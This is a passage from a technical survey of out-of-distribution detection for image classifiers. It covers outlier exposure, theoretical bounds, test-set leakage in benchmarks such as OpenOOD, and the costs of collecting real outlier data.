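An obvious remedy is to give the classifier an extra "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. It put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "other" class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

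Two classes are a very narrow sample of everything that isn't a keyboard or a porcupine, so this experiment shows how an "other" class can fail, but not how often it would fail after broader training. In the 2018 OE experiments, detection improved as the number of outlier classes rose from ten to thirty. Li and colleagues call an "other" class the most natural way to give a classifier the missing option, but they object that its examples must represent future outliers, which builders often can't ensure.

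### A bound on the loss

Domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one distribution and work on another, has a standard result that describes this loss. Let $S$ be the mixture of normal data and outliers used for calibration, and $T$ the mixture that the detector meets in use. If $h$ is a detector from a class of possible detectors $\mathcal{H}$, and $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ are its error rates on the two mixtures, then

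$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The error in use is at most the sum of the error on familiar data, a distance between the two mixtures, and the error $\lambda$ of the best compromise, which is the lowest value of $R_S + R_T$ that any single detector in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. The distance $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of detectors in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on $S$ and how often it disagrees on $T$.

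The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the detector that reaches $\lambda$.

1. On $T$, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree.
2. By the definition of the distance, they disagree on $T$ at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on $S$.
3. On $S$, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$.

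Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound also accounts for the losses of flexible detectors in OD-test. In the two-feature example, one linear detector flags images whose first feature is above 2.5, and another flags images whose two features add up to more than 2.5. They agree on all the normal images and example outliers but disagree on every new outlier. If outliers make up half of each mixture, the distance term is 50 percentage points, which is large enough for the bound to allow a detector to miss every new outlier. Detectors that can only choose a radius always treat (5, 0) and (0, 5) alike, so for them the distance is zero. Enlarging the class of detectors can increase the distance but never reduce it, because it adds pairs that might disagree.

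### Training on a wider range of outliers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a similar bound for OE. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the expected loss on normal data, $R_{\text{aux}}$ that on the training outliers and $R_{\text{out}}$ that on new outliers. If $\hat{w}$ stands for the weights that OE learns, then with high probability

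$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat{w}) + \beta R_{\text{out}}(\hat{w}) \le \min_w \big[R_{\text{in}}(w) + \beta R_{\text{aux}}(w)\big] + \beta L\, W + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of normal images and training outliers, and $L$ limits how quickly the outlier loss can change with the input. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training outliers would have to move to match the new ones. If all the training outliers are at 12 on a number line and all the new ones are at 20, $W$ is 8.

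Collecting more outliers from the same source shrinks the last term but leaves $W$ unchanged. This fits the finding that 50,000 varied web images were almost as useful for OE as a much larger sample. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large $W$ removes the guarantee but doesn't mean that detection will be poor.

Wang and colleagues propose distributional-augmented learning (DAL), which tries to reduce the distance term. DAL trains the network on whichever distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training outliers gives the highest loss. In the new bound, $\max(W-\rho,\, 0)$ replaces $W$.

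A larger radius also makes the training task harder, which raises the first term of the bound. Suppose the normal data extend from 0 to 10, the training outliers are at 12, and the new outliers are at 20. A radius of 3 reduces the distance term from 8 to 5. But the set of distributions then includes outliers at 9, inside the normal data, so the network has to both accept and reject the same inputs.

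Searching through all these distributions is impossible, so DAL uses an equivalent problem that deals with one outlier at a time:

1. Compute the features $e(x)$ of each training outlier $x$ and add a small random change $p$.
2. Adjust $p$ in ten steps to increase $\ell_{\text{out}}(e(x)+p) - \gamma \|p\|_1$, where $\ell_{\text{out}}$ is the OE loss and $\gamma$ is a penalty on large changes.
3. Raise $\gamma$ if the average change is larger than $\rho$, and lower it if the average is smaller.
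4. Train the network on the altered outliers together with the normal images.

Wang and colleagues compared DAL with OE, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers for both. The table gives the percentage of outliers each detector misses when it accepts 95% of the normal images, which come from CIFAR-100.

| Test outliers | OE | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.7 | 19.4 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 16.3 | 16.1 |
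| iSUN (scenes) | 48.0 | 26.1 |
| Textures | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 54.3 | 49.4 |
| Average | 43.1 | 29.7 |

DAL's gain varied between test sets, from 27 points on house numbers to almost nothing on LSUN. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, DAL lowered the average miss rate from 4.7% to 2.7%. It also lowered the CIFAR-10 detector's miss rate on CIFAR-100, a set of near outliers, from 29.4% to 25.5%.

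These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that a smaller distance caused the improvement. DivOE, which makes part of each batch of outliers harder, also improved on OE without relying on this theory. The radius also matters in practice, since training could fail when Wang and colleagues combined a radius of 100 with large steps.

Their bound assumes that the normal data stay the same. If the normal images in use also differ from those in training, the loss on them can rise, and widening the range of outliers does not reduce it.

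### Counting altered normal images as normal

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on shifted normal data in OpenOOD's full-spectrum evaluation. It keeps the usual outliers but adds altered pictures of known classes to the normal test images. For ImageNet these come from three sets:

- ImageNet-C has pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions. The evaluation uses 10,000 of them, spread over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.
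- ImageNet-R shows the classes in other styles, such as paintings.
- ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for the same classes.

A good detector should accept normal images, including shifted ones, and still flag unfamiliar classes. On ImageNet-1K, most detectors' AUROC on near outliers fell by more than 10 points.

The table gives AUROC in per cent for MSP and two other post-hoc scores. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient computed from the prediction, and SHE compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class. The AugMix columns are for a network trained on randomly altered copies of its images.

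| Score | Near: standard | Near: full-spectrum | Near: full-spectrum, AugMix | Far: standard | Far: full-spectrum | Far: full-spectrum, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 85.2 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 67.1 | 90.3 | 83.5 | 81.3 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 69.7 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 |

The averages understate how poorly the detectors handle shifted images. The full-spectrum test has 45,000 ordinary normal images and about 50,000 altered ones, and its AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two groups. MSP falls from 76.0% to 60.8% on this test, so its AUROC on the altered images alone must be about 47%. This means that, slightly more often than not, MSP gives an altered image of a known class a higher outlier score than an image of an unfamiliar class.

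AugMix recovered 8.5 points for SHE on near outliers but did little for far outliers. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2% on near outliers.

### Outlier exposure and accuracy on shifted images

Covariate shift can cause a model to misclassify altered images as well as flag too many of them. Li and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with standard training and one trained with OE on the 597 ImageNet classes from OpenOOD. They measured the accuracy of both on three sets of shifted images. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain pictures of the same classes from other sources, and CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. OE lowered accuracy on the shifted images by more than 10%.

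A test on ordinary images would hardly reveal this, since OE costs only about half a percentage point of accuracy there.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the way OE trains the network to be uncertain on a large and varied set of images. A new photograph of a truck that differs from the CIFAR-10 ones may resemble the training outliers in style, and the network then treats it as an outlier. The choice of datasets may have made the loss worse, because the pictures in STL-10 and most of those in CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as the training outliers did. A network that had learned to be uncertain about ImageNet pictures in general would do badly on both. The shared source can't explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose pictures are all altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

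Whether a detector should flag shifted images depends on its purpose. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* treats them as something to detect, because a classifier is more likely to get them wrong. By that standard, OE did worse than standard training. With Places as the outliers, OE's AUROC for separating corrupted images from ordinary ones was 61.8%, compared with 67.9% for standard training. For restyled images, the figures were 80.5% and 86.7%. In a full-spectrum evaluation, giving altered images scores closer to those of ordinary ones would be an advantage for OE.

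The same paper proposes a measure, outlier-aware accuracy, that doesn't require choosing between these aims. A detector gets credit for accepting images that the classifier labels correctly and for flagging images that the classifier labels wrongly. If a classifier recognises 70 of 100 night photographs, the ideal detector accepts those 70 and flags the other 30. With MSP, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over all thresholds was 66.1% for standard training and 62.3% for OE with YFCC-15M.

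### The defence of outlier exposure

Li and colleagues did find that, with the same CIFAR-10 setup, OE improved detection on most of six test sets with new classes. The exception was MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the photographs used as training outliers. OE can therefore be a good choice for a builder who mainly needs to catch new classes and whose normal images always come from the same camera. It is riskier if the normal images will vary in ways the training set doesn't cover.

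The failures on larger tasks also depend on which outliers the researchers used. Scenes from Places helped detection on ImageNet but hurt it on birds, and neither outlier set consisted of unfamiliar birds, cars or aircraft. On similar fine-grained tasks, MixOE's mixed images improved the detection of unfamiliar classes. OE's failures at scale are therefore partly evidence of unsuitable outliers, although suitable ones are harder to find when the normal data already cover a thousand classes.

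Pre-training on a large and varied collection of images can improve detection even without an outlier loss. In OpenOOD, a classifier built on DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images, detected near and far outliers better than a standard ImageNet classifier of the same size, in the standard and full-spectrum evaluations. It also classified normal images more accurately.

Pre-training may help partly because it exposes networks to images like the test outliers. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for the best of those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, while accuracy on the normal classes hardly changed.

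## Tuning on the outliers used for testing

Pre-training a detector on images from the same source as a test set can leak information about the test outliers. Tuning on those outliers leaks it more directly. A researcher who tries several settings and reports the highest test score will usually overstate how well the detector works, even if every setting is equally good.

### How choosing the best result inflates it

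Suppose a detector has 20 settings, each with a true AUROC of 90%, and a test measures each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of the 20 errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.7 points. A researcher who reports the best measured score will therefore report 93.7% on average, although the same setting would average 90% on fresh outliers.

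The overstatement grows slowly as more settings are tried, from 2.3 points for five settings to 5.0 points for 100. If two detectors were equally good, one tuned over 100 settings would therefore appear 2.7 points better than one tuned over five. The overstatement is smaller if one setting really is much better than the rest, because that setting will usually score highest even without a lucky error. It is also smaller if the errors are correlated, as they tend to be when every setting is tested on the same images. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 3.7 points to 1.2.

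These errors come from the limited number of images and the choice of dataset. At an AUROC of 90%, a test with 130 normal images and 130 outliers would give a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, while 10,000 of each would reduce it to about 0.2. But a setting may suit house numbers better than it suits outliers in general, and collecting more house numbers doesn't correct for that. Testing on new images from the tuning dataset therefore removes only the error from the limited number of images.

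### Forms of leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test outliers influences a detector that is supposed to face unknown ones. Its main forms, in rough order of severity, are:

1. **The same examples.** The researcher tunes and tests on the same images, so both kinds of error inflate the result.
2. **The same dataset.** The tuning and test images are different but come from one dataset, so the detector can learn to recognise that dataset.
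3. **The same categories.** The datasets differ but show the same things. A detector trained on web pictures of bicycles and tested on other bicycles is doing ordinary classification.
4. **The same source with different categories.** The detector can still learn how one collection selected, cropped and compressed its pictures.
5. **A checkpoint chosen on test outliers.** A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. The researcher trains without the test outliers but keeps the copy that detects them best.
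6. **Field-wide reuse of one benchmark.** Each researcher follows the rules, but the methods that survive are those that did well on the same few test sets.

The order is only approximate. Choosing a checkpoint uses the test examples themselves, but only to pick from a limited number of checkpoints. How much this distorts the results depends on how noisy the test is and how much the checkpoints differ.

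### Early detectors tuned for each test set

The best-known early detectors used outliers from each test dataset for tuning. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues split every outlier dataset into tuning and test parts, so no image appeared in both, but the parameters could still suit that particular dataset. They also tuned ODIN on six datasets and found similar error rates on three test sets, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. Techapanurak and colleagues later used CIFAR-100 as the normal data and found that ODIN lost eleven points on SVHN when tuned on other datasets. The effect of tuning on a different dataset therefore varies.

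The original Mahalanobis detector used a separate set of layer weights for each outlier dataset. Tajwar and colleagues avoided these weights in their comparison by using only the layer before the output. The GAN method that Hendrycks and colleagues compared with outlier exposure (OE) was also tuned for each test set, so they warned that their OE results were not directly comparable with the published results for ODIN or the GAN.

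Tuning and testing on the same normal images can also inflate a detector's results. This may have happened with one detector that *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) discusses. Its developers tuned it without outliers but used the same CIFAR validation images for tuning and testing.

Zhang and colleagues list tuning or training on test outliers among the common errors in the field. One of their examples is OpenGAN, which trains a GAN on a classifier's features and uses the part that recognises fakes as the detector. For OpenOOD, they tuned it on outliers separate from those used for testing. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its average AUROC was 53.7% on near outliers and 54.6% on far ones, little better than chance. Other differences from the original set-up may have contributed.

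The first version of OpenOOD had a problem of its own, since its training outliers shared categories with its test outliers.

### What a detector gains from seeing the test dataset

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much a detector gains from tuning on other images from the test dataset. They split each outlier dataset in half and fitted every detector twice, once on half of the test dataset and once on halves of all the other datasets. They then evaluated both versions on the same test images. The difference between the two AUROCs is the gain from tuning on that particular dataset.

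As a baseline, they used a score with nothing to tune:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

Here $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the input's features, scaled to unit length, and the mean of class $c$. An input close to one class and far from most others gets a low score, which marks it as normal.

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The 13 scores in the middle rows include the distance to the nearest class, the energy, and the gap between the two largest logits.

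| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet: same dataset | ImageNet: other datasets | CIFAR-100: same dataset | CIFAR-100: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A small network on 13 scores | 93.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| Weights for all the features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

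On ImageNet, weighting all the features seems to improve on the baseline by almost ten points, but the gain is only 2.5 points when the test dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of nearly 14 points becomes a loss of six. The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. When the detector fitted on all the features accepts 95% of normal images, it misses 5% of ImageNet's outliers if the test dataset was used for tuning and 35% if it wasn't. On CIFAR-100, it misses 26% and 80%.

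A simple model explains the gap. Suppose the normal data and each outlier dataset form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, and scale the features so that normal images vary equally in every direction. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the centre of the normal data to the centre of test dataset $t$. The best linear detector for that dataset measures along $\Delta_t$. A detector fitted on the other datasets measures along their average displacement, which lies at an angle $\theta_t$ to it. If $d'$ is the separation between the clouds along the detector's direction, in standard deviations, then

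$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{other}} = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$$

For a displacement of 3 and an angle of 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5 and the AUROC from 98.3% to 85.6%. Lee and Kang found a correlation of 0.975 between the formula's predictions and the measured gaps across 274 combinations of detector and ImageNet network.

They attribute most of the gap to features that reveal which class an outlier resembles. For example, if many texture images fall near the class "honeycomb", a detector can learn to flag anything near that class, which doesn't help it detect house numbers. To test this, they fitted one detector on the distances to all the classes in a fixed order and another on the same distances sorted by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap was 8.3 points with the fixed order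 and 3.1 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8. The gap was larger with the fixed order for every network.

The number of parameters mattered less. When Lee and Kang increased the number of parameters fitted on the 13 scores from 13 to about 540,000, the gap grew by only 1.6 points. Fitting on more outlier datasets narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

### The splits in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues designed the current version of OpenOOD to prevent the more serious forms of leakage. They hold out a tenth of the normal test images for tuning, which is 1,000 for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet, and specify separate outliers for training, tuning and testing:

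| Normal data | Training outliers | Tuning outliers | Test set from the tuning source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 597 ImageNet classes | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images in 20 classes | Tiny ImageNet, one of two near sets |
| ImageNet-200 | 800 ImageNet classes | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | OpenImage-O, one of three far sets |
| ImageNet-1K | None | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | OpenImage-O, one of three far sets |

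The 597 classes are the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, minus 203 related to CIFAR's classes, which were identified using WordNet, a database of word meanings. The benchmark's software tries different parameters on the tuning images and keeps the ones that give the highest AUROC. Researchers also use these images to choose checkpoints, so the test outliers don't affect the choice of parameters or checkpoints.

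The last column of the table shows the remaining leak, which could give a detector tuned on real outliers an advantage on that test set over one tuned on noise or held-out classes.

Lee and Kang found no such advantage when they tuned a single constant on these designated outliers. For both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the average AUROC was within 0.02 points of the result from tuning on other datasets. Tuning more parameters could bring a larger benefit.

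This leak is relevant to the comparison by Mondal and colleagues, in which tuning the seven-parameter detector PLF on OpenImage-O instead of held-out classes raised its average score on ImageNet's three far-outlier test sets by 3.4 points. PLF already scored 91.0% on the OpenImage-O test set when tuned on held-out classes, so even a perfect score there would have raised the average by only 3.0 points. PLF must therefore have improved on at least one of the other two test sets.

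The advantage from the shared source was probably much smaller than 3.0 points. When Lee and Kang fitted weights for eight scores, access to the test dataset during fitting added 1.7 points on ImageNet. A similar advantage for PLF on OpenImage-O would add about 0.6 points to the average.

The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that real tuning outliers help even when the test outliers come from a different source. PLF gained 3.0 points on near outliers, which could be entirely due to Tiny ImageNet, but it also gained 2.0 points on far outliers, none of which come from Tiny ImageNet. The shared source therefore weakens the claim that real tuning data works better for far outliers but doesn't overturn it. The overlap matters more when a detector wins by less than a point.

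### Checkpoints chosen on test labels

In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) audited detectors of anomalous graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and can represent, for example, the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The detectors train only on normal graphs and should flag any graph that is unusual as a whole. The paper for UB-GOLD, a benchmark for this task, discloses that hyperparameters were tuned on the test graphs and calls the results upper bounds. Lu and Yan found that the benchmark's code also keeps the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, which the paper doesn't mention.

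They retrained UB-GOLD's 12 detectors on nine datasets, holding out 20% of the normal training graphs. From each training run they took three checkpoints:

- the one with the highest AUROC on the labelled test graphs;
- the final one;
- the one with the lowest average anomaly score on the held-out normal graphs, a rule that requires no anomalies.

The training run and hyperparameters stay the same, so this design isolates the choice of checkpoint. A separate run used default hyperparameters and the rule based on normal graphs.

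On average, the fully test-tuned version scored 5.66 points higher than the version with default hyperparameters and no test labels. Choosing the checkpoint accounted for 4.13 of those points and tuning the hyperparameters for 1.53. Tuning on separate anomalies might also have improved on the defaults, so not all of the 1.53 points can be attributed to leakage. The defaults may themselves have been tuned earlier on the same datasets.

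The table gives the average AUROC (%) of four leading detectors.

| Detector | Test labels | Final checkpoint | Normal graphs | Normal graphs, default hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTGAD | 76.1 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| SIGNET | 74.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| GOOD-D | 72.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| OCGTL | 72.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 60.1 |

CVTGAD leads SIGNET by 1.4 points when the checkpoint is chosen using test labels, but trails it by 0.5 points when it is chosen using only normal graphs. Both stay ahead of the other detectors under every checkpoint rule as long as they use the tuned hyperparameters, but the ranking of those other detectors is less stable.

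A checkpoint chosen with test labels may score higher because it is better or just by chance. To separate the two, Lu and Yan chose checkpoints on half of the test graphs in eight of the datasets and measured them on the other half. These checkpoints beat the final ones by 2.9 points. Choosing and measuring on the same half added another 3.6 points, so a little over half of the total gain came from reusing the graphs.

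They also shuffled the test labels, which left nothing real to detect. The best checkpoint still beat the final one by 3.8 points on average, as the example with 20 equally good settings would suggest.

In another experiment, the normal graphs and the anomalies came from different datasets, as in most OOD tests. Choosing the checkpoint with test labels raised AUROC by 8.1 points compared with using the rule based on normal graphs. Tuning the hyperparameters had no clear benefit. Selecting with test labels may raise scores less on image benchmarks, because several of the graph datasets have fewer than a thousand graphs and small test sets give noisier scores.

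The practice is common in this field. Lu and Yan examined 14 other code bases. Eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters, and five showed no sign of doing so. For the remaining one, Lu and Yan could not determine which results the paper had reported.

Field-wide reuse is harder to measure. Lu and Yan cite earlier studies which found that a research community can reuse a large public test set for years with little overfitting. This is somewhat reassuring about the images in OpenOOD's test sets, but less so about the choice of datasets, because a method can work well on textures and house numbers without working well on other outliers. MVTec AD 2, a newer benchmark for manufacturing defects, limits reuse by keeping its test labels on a server.

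### When the outliers are known in advance

Training on the test categories is legitimate if those are the outliers the detector has to catch. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls this few-shot outlier exposure and describes two uses for it. A team can collect a few known outliers to make a system safer, and operators can add each outlier they discover to the next round of training.

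The main experiment used a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the large edition of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Without any outliers from CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of 96.2%. The researchers then added known outliers in three steps:

1. Take a few labelled images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and repeat them during training so that they are not swamped by the normal images.
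2. Train a linear classifier on the transformer's features to recognise all 110 classes.
3. Add up the probabilities of the 100 normal classes, and treat a low total as a sign of an outlier.

| Outlier images per class | AUROC, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC, not fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.70 | 88.73 |
| 2 | 99.02 | 92.94 |
| 10 | 99.46 | 95.73 |
| 100 | 99.67 | 97.70 |

Ten images, one from each class, removed about two-thirds of the remaining error. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning already groups images of the same class closely, so one example is enough to show where an outlier class lies. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, there was less room for improvement, and one image per class raised the AUROC from 98.5% to 99.0%.

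The method also worked on genetic sequences. The normal data were ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016. Adding examples of these 60 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 76.7% to 88.5%. The benchmark was designed to imitate encounters with undiscovered bacteria. When the training data include examples of the test classes, it instead measures how well a laboratory can recognise new bacteria after sequencing a few of each kind.

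A researcher who writes outlier labels with the test set in mind can leak information about it without using any of its images. Given only the names of CIFAR-100's classes, the image-and-text model CLIP detected CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the names of CIFAR-10's classes as outlier labels raised this to 94.7%. For pictures of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

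These results measure how well a detector catches new examples of known outlier classes from the same source. Suppose a bird classifier's camera often photographs squirrels. Its builders can train the detector on some squirrel pictures, test it on others and fairly report that it catches 99% of squirrels. They can't infer from that figure whether it will catch a cat, and it would be unfair to rank it against detectors that weren't trained on squirrels.

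## How to test whether a real dataset is worth adding

A detector's builders can also test it on outlier sources not used to calibrate it, to see whether adding a real outlier dataset improves it enough to justify the cost.

### A comparison that leaves out one source at a time

Suppose a team has six sets of real outliers from different places. It can compare them with the cheaper kinds of outlier as follows:

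1. Merge any datasets with a common origin, such as the same camera or website, and count them as one source.
2. Lock one source away for a final test.
3. Split the normal data into separate parts for fitting the detector, choosing its settings and testing it. Add a test set of shifted normal inputs that the classifier still labels correctly, such as photographs from another season.
4. Calibrate the detector once with noise, once with held-out classes and once with synthetic outliers.
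5. Calibrate it five more times with real outliers, leaving out a different source each time. Use the same network, number of outliers and range of settings as in step 4.
6. Set every threshold by the same rule, such as the conformal one. Measure AUROC and misses on each left-out source, and false alarms on both ordinary and shifted normal inputs.
7. For each source, subtract the result of the cheap version from that of the real one.
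8. Recalibrate the winner, using all five sources if real data won, and test it once on the locked-away source.

The team should decide before step 6 which cheap version it will use in step 7, because picking the best of the three afterwards would favour the cheap side by chance. To judge a single dataset it might buy, the team can calibrate the detector with and without it and test both calibrations on all the other sources.

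Relying on one real tuning set would make the comparison fragile. Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors on different real datasets and found that the choice of dataset could change even the detectors' ranking.

The splits in step 3 use up normal data quickly. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) needed four separate sets of normal images to fit, calibrate, select and test their combined detectors. They warn that this may be too many where data are scarce.

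### Why the source is the unit that counts

Suppose real outliers change the AUROC on the five left-out sources by +6, +4, +1, −1 and +2 points. The mean gain is 2.4 points and the standard deviation $s$ is 2.7. With $k = 5$ sources, the 95% interval for the mean is

$$2.4 \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 2.4 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{2.7}{\sqrt{5}} = 2.4 \pm 3.4$$

or from about −1 to 5.8. The factor $t = 2.78$ comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for estimating the spread from only five values. The real data probably help, but the experiment hasn't settled it. If the mean and spread stayed the same, the team would need eight sources for an interval that excludes zero.

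Even this interval may be too narrow. Any two rounds share three of their four calibration sources, so the five results aren't fully independent. The calculation also treats the sources as a random sample of those the detector will encounter, which they rarely are.

Counting images instead of sources would make the result look far more certain. Suppose the true gain varies between sources with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and between single outliers from one source with a standard deviation of 20. With $n$ outliers from each source, the standard error of the mean gain is

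$$\sqrt{\frac{2.7^2}{k} + \frac{20^2}{kn}}$$

For five sources with 100 outliers each, this is 1.50 points. Collecting 10,000 outliers from each source lowers it only to 1.21, and more images from the same five sources would not lower it further. Using ten sources with 100 outliers each lowers it to 1.06 and takes 1,000 images instead of 50,000.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured how much random splits mislead when data come from several places. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, they trained models to diagnose heart conditions from 103,438 electrocardiograms. Merging databases of common origin left five sources. Each source in turn served as the "new hospital", and they used the other four to predict how well a model would do there, once by splitting the pooled recordings at random and once by leaving out one source at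 a time.

The table shows the average error of these predictions in AUROC points, with the standard deviation in brackets. A positive error means the prediction was too high.

| Model | Random split | One source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +11.2 (11.3) | −0.6 (13.7) |
| Transformer | +4.0 (2.6) | −3.0 (3.4) |
| Logistic regression | +4.7 (4.1) | +0.1 (4.5) |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +6.8 (3.3) | +0.4 (2.6) |

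Leaving out sources removed most of the optimism, but the predictions varied more for three of the four models. This was ordinary classification rather than outlier detection, but both face the problem of an unfamiliar source.

The method tends to slightly underestimate performance because each round trains on one source fewer than the final model. In the outlier comparison, this puts the real data at a disadvantage, since the real version uses four sources in each round but would use five in the final model. Only adding more sources can reduce this bias.

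### What misses and false alarms cost

AUROC takes no account of how rare outliers are or what each kind of error costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are outliers, $m$ the miss rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate, and $c_m$ and $c_f$ the costs of one miss and one false alarm. The expected cost per input is

$$C = \pi\, c_m\, m + (1-\pi)\, c_f\, f$$

Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are outliers, and the detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 80 outliers and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only 1.6% of its 5,075 alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%. A detector that is better on average over all thresholds may be worse at such a strict threshold, so the team should compare versions at the false-alarm rate it intends to use.

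Suppose calibrating with real outliers raises detection to 90% and false alarms to 5.1%. The detector then catches ten more outliers but produces about 100 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Shifted normal inputs can change this answer. If they make up a tenth of the traffic and the new version flags 12% of them instead of 10%, it raises about 200 more false alarms. If the 5.1% was measured on ordinary images alone, the total increase is nearly 300 false alarms, and a miss has to be about 30 times as bad as a false alarm for the new version to be worth using.

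A dataset also has a price $D$, which the team pays once. It pays off over $N$ inputs if

$$N\,(C_{\text{without}} - C_{\text{with}}) > D$$

If a miss costs $500 and a false alarm costs $2, and we ignore the shifted inputs, the improved detector saves about $4,800 per 100,000 inputs. A dataset that costs $50,000 would pay for itself after just over a million inputs.

### What 300 outliers can prove

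Suppose a detector catches all 300 outliers in a sample from one source. If its true miss rate on that source were $p$, the chance of no misses would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% at $p = 1.0\%$, so the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of outliers.

The same limit holds if the team set the threshold at the lowest score among the 300 outliers. It doesn't hold if the team also used the outliers to choose the detector's parameters or train the network, because the detector may then fit those particular examples. The outliers must also be independent draws, whereas 300 video frames of one fallen crate are closer to a single observation.

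About any other source, the 300 outliers prove nothing, and neither would 3,000.

The calculation also applies to whole sources. If a detector does acceptably on all five left-out sources, and those five are a random sample of the sources in deployment, the team can be 95% confident only that it will fail on fewer than 45% of deployment sources. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 left-out sources without a failure.

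### The costs of a real dataset

Collecting rare outliers requires checking many normal inputs. At one outlier per 1,000 inputs, finding 300 takes about 300,000 checks, or 830 hours at ten seconds each. Checking only the inputs that the existing detector flags reduces this to about 19,000 checks and 53 hours in the example above. But the resulting set excludes the outliers that the detector misses, which are the ones the team most needs.

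Some kinds of outlier are scarce no matter how long a team searches. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of machine sounds, where engineers can record plenty of audio from machines running without defects. It adds that large, varied outlier sets are not always available.

Labelling errors matter even in a test set. If 5% of the supposed outliers are actually normal, a perfect detector scores an AUROC of only 97.5%, because it can do no better than chance on the mislabelled ones. This 2.5-point loss is as large as the gain in the worked example. In training, mislabelled outliers can also lower the network's confidence on inputs that belong to its own classes.

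The right to use the data may be limited too. A licence that permits research may not permit use in a product, and the owners of a public collection can withdraw it, as happened with 80 Million Tiny Images. Patient records and street photographs also raise privacy questions. Mondal and colleagues list cost and the sensitivity of the data among the reasons a team may have no real outliers.

### Estimating performance without labelled outliers

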